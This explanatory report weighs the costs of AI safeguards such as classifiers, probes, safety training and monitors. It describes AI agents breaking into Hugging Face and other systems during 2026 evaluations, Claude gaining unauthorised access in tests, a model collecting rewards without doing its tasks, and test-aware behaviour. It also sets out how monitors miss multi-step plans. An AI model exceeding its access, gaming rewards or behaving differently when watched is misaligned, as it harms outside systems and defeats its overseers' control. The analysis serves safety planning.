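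Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, would move many safeguards further from the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request, because the harm depends on how somebody will use the output. A persuasive e-mail, for example, could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. E-mail filters and bank checks can stop the fraud no matter which model or person wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures that nobody has predicted.

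This approach has an economic advantage. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better protected against AI failures, ordinary bugs and power cuts, so it can justify the cost without a good estimate of any one of these risks. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work. A programmer who checks an assistant's work can benefit from it even if it is wrong a tenth of the time, but a business that lets the same assistant act alone may not.

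Resilience helps much less with irreversible losses, such as the leaked secrets Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example. The engineer writing for MIRI goes further and doubts that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence, so he would rely on not building one. He notes that a well-run American refinery normally accepts a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 that any single source of danger will kill one person. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

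That comparison is inexact because the survey asked for opinions about a whole field over an unspecified period, whereas the refinery's figure covers one hazard in one year and draws on decades of records. His request for better information is more useful. Engineers in mature industries estimate a risk before and after a safety measure, and call what is left the residual risk. He knew of no major AI company that had published anything like an estimate of the residual risk from its work.

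### Which conclusions survive?

The break-even rule works for learned systems because it doesn't depend on how a failure happens. But it requires knowing how much a technique reduces the yearly probability of failure, which may be much harder to measure for these systems.

The technique in the worked example costs $1.5m a year, so it is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of the severe failure by at least 37.5%. Suppose tests show a 50% reduction, but half of that reduction appears only when the model recognises that it is being tested. The true reduction is then 25%, which saves only $1m a year. The firm should turn the technique down, but it could not work this out from the test results.

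A cheaper technique can be worth buying on much weaker evidence. If a repair like those of Chen and colleagues cost $10,000 a year, including new tests for each version, it would break even if it lowered the chance of the same failure by 0.25%. The firm would still need some reason to think the repair does not make other failures more likely, since a small increase in another severe risk could cancel the benefit.

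Firms that run different models still benefit from sharing a training method and its tests, but each has to check that the repair works on its own model and check again after every retraining. A limit on payments doesn't need these checks when the model changes, so a firm that doubts its estimates has good reason to buy that kind of protection first.

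## What do AI companies pay for safeguards, what do they share, and what have failures cost them?

AI companies rarely publish how much money they spend on safety. But they and outside researchers have measured several drawbacks of safeguards, such as extra computation, refused requests and lower test scores. A company that knows what it spends on running its models can convert some of these measurements into dollars.

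### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier is a separate model that judges whether a conversation is harmful and can cut off an answer partway through. Developers write plain-language rules about what to allow and block, have a language model generate many examples of both, and train the classifier on them.

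*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the recurring cost of an early version of the classifiers. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of requests from ordinary users. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. A provider that spends $100m a year on running its models would pay another $23.7m. If it received 100 million requests a day, it would also refuse about 380,000 more of them, nearly all probably harmless.

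Anthropic had also paid a one-off cost to test the idea. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten dangerous questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, so the best evidence of protection and the low cost figures come from different systems.

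Anthropic then cut the recurring cost, mainly by using its expensive classifier less often (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In one version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one that cost three times as much per request. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per request, screening costs a third of a unit and the second check adds an average of a tenth, for a total of about 0.43 units.

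The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was.

| System | Added computation, as a share of the previous generation's | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Requests refused |
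|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for everything | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation that the previous generation added, not of the cost of running Claude. If the previous generation still added about 23.7%, the new system adds about 0.8%, which is $0.8m a year for the provider that spends $100m.

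Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous-generation system in their own comparison refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably get more than their share of needless refusals.

The evidence that the new system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. But for a company, the same protection at a small fraction of the price would be enough to justify the change.

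### How safety training affects reasoning

Safety training can also make a model less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using either refusals that included long reasoning or refusals preceded by only a short, fixed thought. They measured the model's average score on three math and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

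| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, a one-off cost of about $4 to $6 if each processor costs $3 an hour. The lower score is a recurring cost because it affects every later user. If a wrong answer is worthless, each correct one costs 13% more after the training on long reasoning and 95% more after the training on short refusals. The training on short refusals left the model reasoning worse than it did before it learned to reason.

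The drop in test scores varied a lot between models. On one of the tests, the training on long reasoning lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but it also reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to show that the trade-off is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, although they suggest that it seems to be. Their safety training contained only harmful questions, and a company could mix in ordinary problems to preserve the model's other skills. All three models were built on the same base model, and one of the three tests has only 30 problems.

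Several groups have since tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists two main approaches. Some researchers write safety examples that include suitable reasoning, and others freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the reasoning score before safety training minus the score afterwards, or zero if the score has not fallen. Its method teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks moderately difficult training questions, and finally rewards answers that can be checked automatically. If a method like this removed the tax, developers would pay for the research once, and users would no longer get weaker reasoning every time they used the model. That would make the method an especially good candidate for sharing.

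### What it costs to monitor a model

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads what an AI agent thinks and does and looks for signs of trouble. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what a language-model monitor costs. In simplified form:

**cost = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written × number of repeats)**

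Expensive models cost about ten times as much per token as cheap ones. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a score produces 10 to 100 times as many tokens as one that gives only a brief verdict. Developers sometimes ask for several scores and average them, which also raises the cost.

How often the monitor reads can matter even more. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and produces 1,000 tokens at each. A monitor that reads the whole run once at the end reads 100,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far after each step reads about 5 million, fifty times as many. But a monitor that waits until the end can't stop the agent before it does harm. Reading only the newest step each time costs less than rereading everything, but it misses plans that look suspicious only when several steps are read together.

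OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring in a full-scale system takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, though this varies substantially between tasks. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computation. If the investigators find a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

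At that rate, monitoring $100m of computation a year costs about $20m. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, OpenAI's system also has to follow an agent through long tasks, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI is less efficient.

### Can a company pay the tax on only the riskiest tasks?

Both companies save money by keeping their most expensive checks for suspicious cases. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a 2026 proposal, extends this idea to the agents themselves. A company would use slow, expensive and thoroughly tested agents for the few tasks that could cause a catastrophe, and ordinary agents for everything else. If every task normally costs the same, the total rises by

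**share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)**

A tenfold cost on 1% of tasks therefore raises the total by 9%.

| Share of tasks | Cost multiple | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 5.5% | 10 | 49.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 900% |

For a company that spends $100m a year on its agents, the first option costs $9m. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10bn loss by 0.09 percentage points. Using the expensive agents for everything would cost $900m more and would have to lower that chance by 9 percentage points to break even. A safeguard can therefore be worth buying for a few tasks even if it is too expensive to use for all of them.

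However, critical tasks may be larger than average. The proposal's examples include developing and releasing advanced AI models, which takes far more computation than answering an e-mail. If the riskiest 1% of tasks account for 10% of spending, making those tasks ten times as expensive raises total spending by 90%. The increase would be 9% if they accounted for only 1% of spending.

The main weakness is that the company has to know in advance which tasks are dangerous. If its selection misses 40% of the risk, the expensive agents can prevent at most 60% of the expected loss, however reliable they are. The company can select more tasks to miss fewer dangerous ones, but this quickly raises the cost. If it selected 5.5% of tasks, the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on, the total cost would rise by nearly half.

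According to the proposal, risk might be too widely spread for this to work, but that is unlikely. The proposal describes two ways to find the critical tasks. One is to list the obvious ones, such as moving a large company's database. The other is to arrange the work so that only a few tasks can do much damage, as firms do when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send them requests. The second way is more reliable because the company doesn't have to predict what each task might lead to, but it works only if ordinary agents can't gain access that nobody gave them.

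OpenAI's experience in 2026 illustrates both problems. Before the summer, it mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It considered these the riskiest activities and did not monitor all of the other work in which models used tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and nobody had given them access to the internet.

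Anthropic had overlooked the same kind of task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security programme that spring and says the company overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Few organisations know as much about AI risks as these two, but neither had put its strongest protection where the failures happened.

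### What the failures of 2026 cost

The July incident harmed other companies as well as OpenAI. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

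Most of what is known about the cost to OpenAI and Anthropic consists of work that they stopped:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Until new rules were in place, by the end of August |
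| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars. No published total includes delayed products, staff time and the losses of Hugging Face and the other services.

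According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept some smaller training runs on hold even after it restarted the largest one. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. A shelved release can cost a company far more than an investigation, because the company has already paid to develop the model and earns nothing from it. Neither OpenAI nor these reports gave a figure for the lost sales.

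Even without exact figures, the break-even rule suggests that some of the missing safeguards would have been cheap. Suppose a company spends $25m a year on computation for its cybersecurity evaluations, and a two-week delay would cost it $200m in profit. Monitoring all of that computation at OpenAI's estimated rate would cost $5m a year, so it would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such a delay by 2.5 percentage points. A reduction of that size is easy to believe after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

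OpenAI says tests it ran afterwards indicate that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It had reduced them for the evaluation because it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try. Besides using computation, those safeguards would have limited what OpenAI learned about the model. A better-sealed test environment avoids this problem because it limits what a model can reach without making it refuse.

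OpenAI also acknowledged, according to Axios, that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Knight Capital's staff overlooked e-mails about the fault in its trading system, and Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A monitor's value depends on someone acting on its warnings, so its price should include the cost of checking them.

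### What Anthropic spent before its incidents

Anthropic had already accepted considerable lost work and delay to prevent failures that year. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had begun to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with programs that score the model's attempts) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back into use only after repairing them.

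In April, it also began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year and the average move lasted three months, the moves cost about $15m in salaries. Delaying the features may have cost more.

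These costs were mainly one-off, but some of the work recurs because Anthropic has to check each new environment it creates. Before the freeze, it was adding environments faster than its reviewers could examine them.

To see what the checks had prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

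This is unusually direct evidence that a safety technique prevents severe failures, because it compares results with and without the technique. But it probably overstates the benefit, because only about a tenth of the environments in Anthropic's ordinary training had problems of any kind, including broken tasks that a model could not exploit. Anthropic was also judging its own work, and it accepts that flaws its checks missed may have contributed to the July incidents.

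### What the companies share

A test based on one company's failure can help others. Anthropic's simulations, for example, drew on details that OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI built its own test from the same incident, placing tempting targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra model never did. The incident was expensive, but every developer can now look for the same behaviour before release.

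Other evaluation tools are free to use. The UK AI Security Institute has released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models. Anthropic has released Petri, which uses one model to test another for bad behaviour through many simulated conversations. A company that uses these tools avoids most of the development cost but must still pay for computation and people who can interpret the results.

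In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published their findings. Such an outside check costs little because the tests already exist. It also partly avoids the problem that a developer may repair its model until it passes the developer's own tests. However, neither company could examine the other's training, and both chose which results to publish.

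The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The founders and several charities also set up a fund of more than $10m for safety research. That is less than the estimated $15m in salaries for the engineers whom Anthropic alone moved in 2026. The Forum doesn't regularly inspect and grade its members, as INPO does, and it has no regulator behind it that can shut down a member's operations.

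An outside tester's error can expose the public to a model that its developer keeps well contained. Anthropic's three incidents happened because an outside testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same rules. Testers must normally cut off internet access and check that it is off before every evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor it in real time. The rules cost little to write and share, so most of the expense is recurring and falls on the testers.

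### Competition law and secrecy

Competition law makes some kinds of cooperation riskier than others. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard against its effect on competition. But if competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts can condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. A promise by several AI companies to delay their next models could look like one of these agreements, even if safety were the only motive. This is probably why Anthropic called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for companies to pace development together.

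Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret. Sharma and colleagues withheld parts of their method to protect the classifiers from attackers. Some safeguards are also hard to transfer. Anthropic's probe reads the internal activity of one Claude model, so a competitor could copy the method but would have to train its own probe.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is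 missing, apart from exceptions they mark.

OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The warning signs Axios describes appeared weeks before the breach. An investigation limited to that week can establish how the agents behaved, but it is much less able to explain why the company did not stop them sooner.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost a company $4m a year, which is small compared with the cost of one delayed model. It is harder to decide what the evaluators may see, whether they may publish it without the company's approval, and who pays them.

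### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, once included a much more expensive promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published risk reports and safety plans instead.

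Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Anthropic blamed the change on a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also pointed to the US government's opposition to regulation. Engadget connects the change with a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, but people at Anthropic had argued for the change for about a year. Anthropic had always warned in the old policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

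A company could sincerely want a pause and still refuse to go first. Suppose the safeguards it could build during a three-month pause would lower its expected losses by $1bn. If it pauses alone, customers switch to its rivals and it loses $2bn. If every developer pauses, few customers can switch and it loses only $0.5bn. So it should join a general pause but not pause alone, like the airlines that find it worth screening luggage only if the others do.

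This supports Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't show that the company's choice was right for everyone else. Its argument depends on its models being safer than the ones customers would use instead, which outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake, having raised $30bn that month at a valuation of $380bn. A commitment to pause would have protected the public most when it was most expensive for Anthropic to keep, and the new policy lets the company continue in those circumstances.

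Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, even though it had dropped the promise. But OpenAI was holding back training in the same weeks, so Anthropic stood to lose less ground to a major rival than if it had paused alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both companies were slowing some work and restricting some releases, but neither was stopping entirely.
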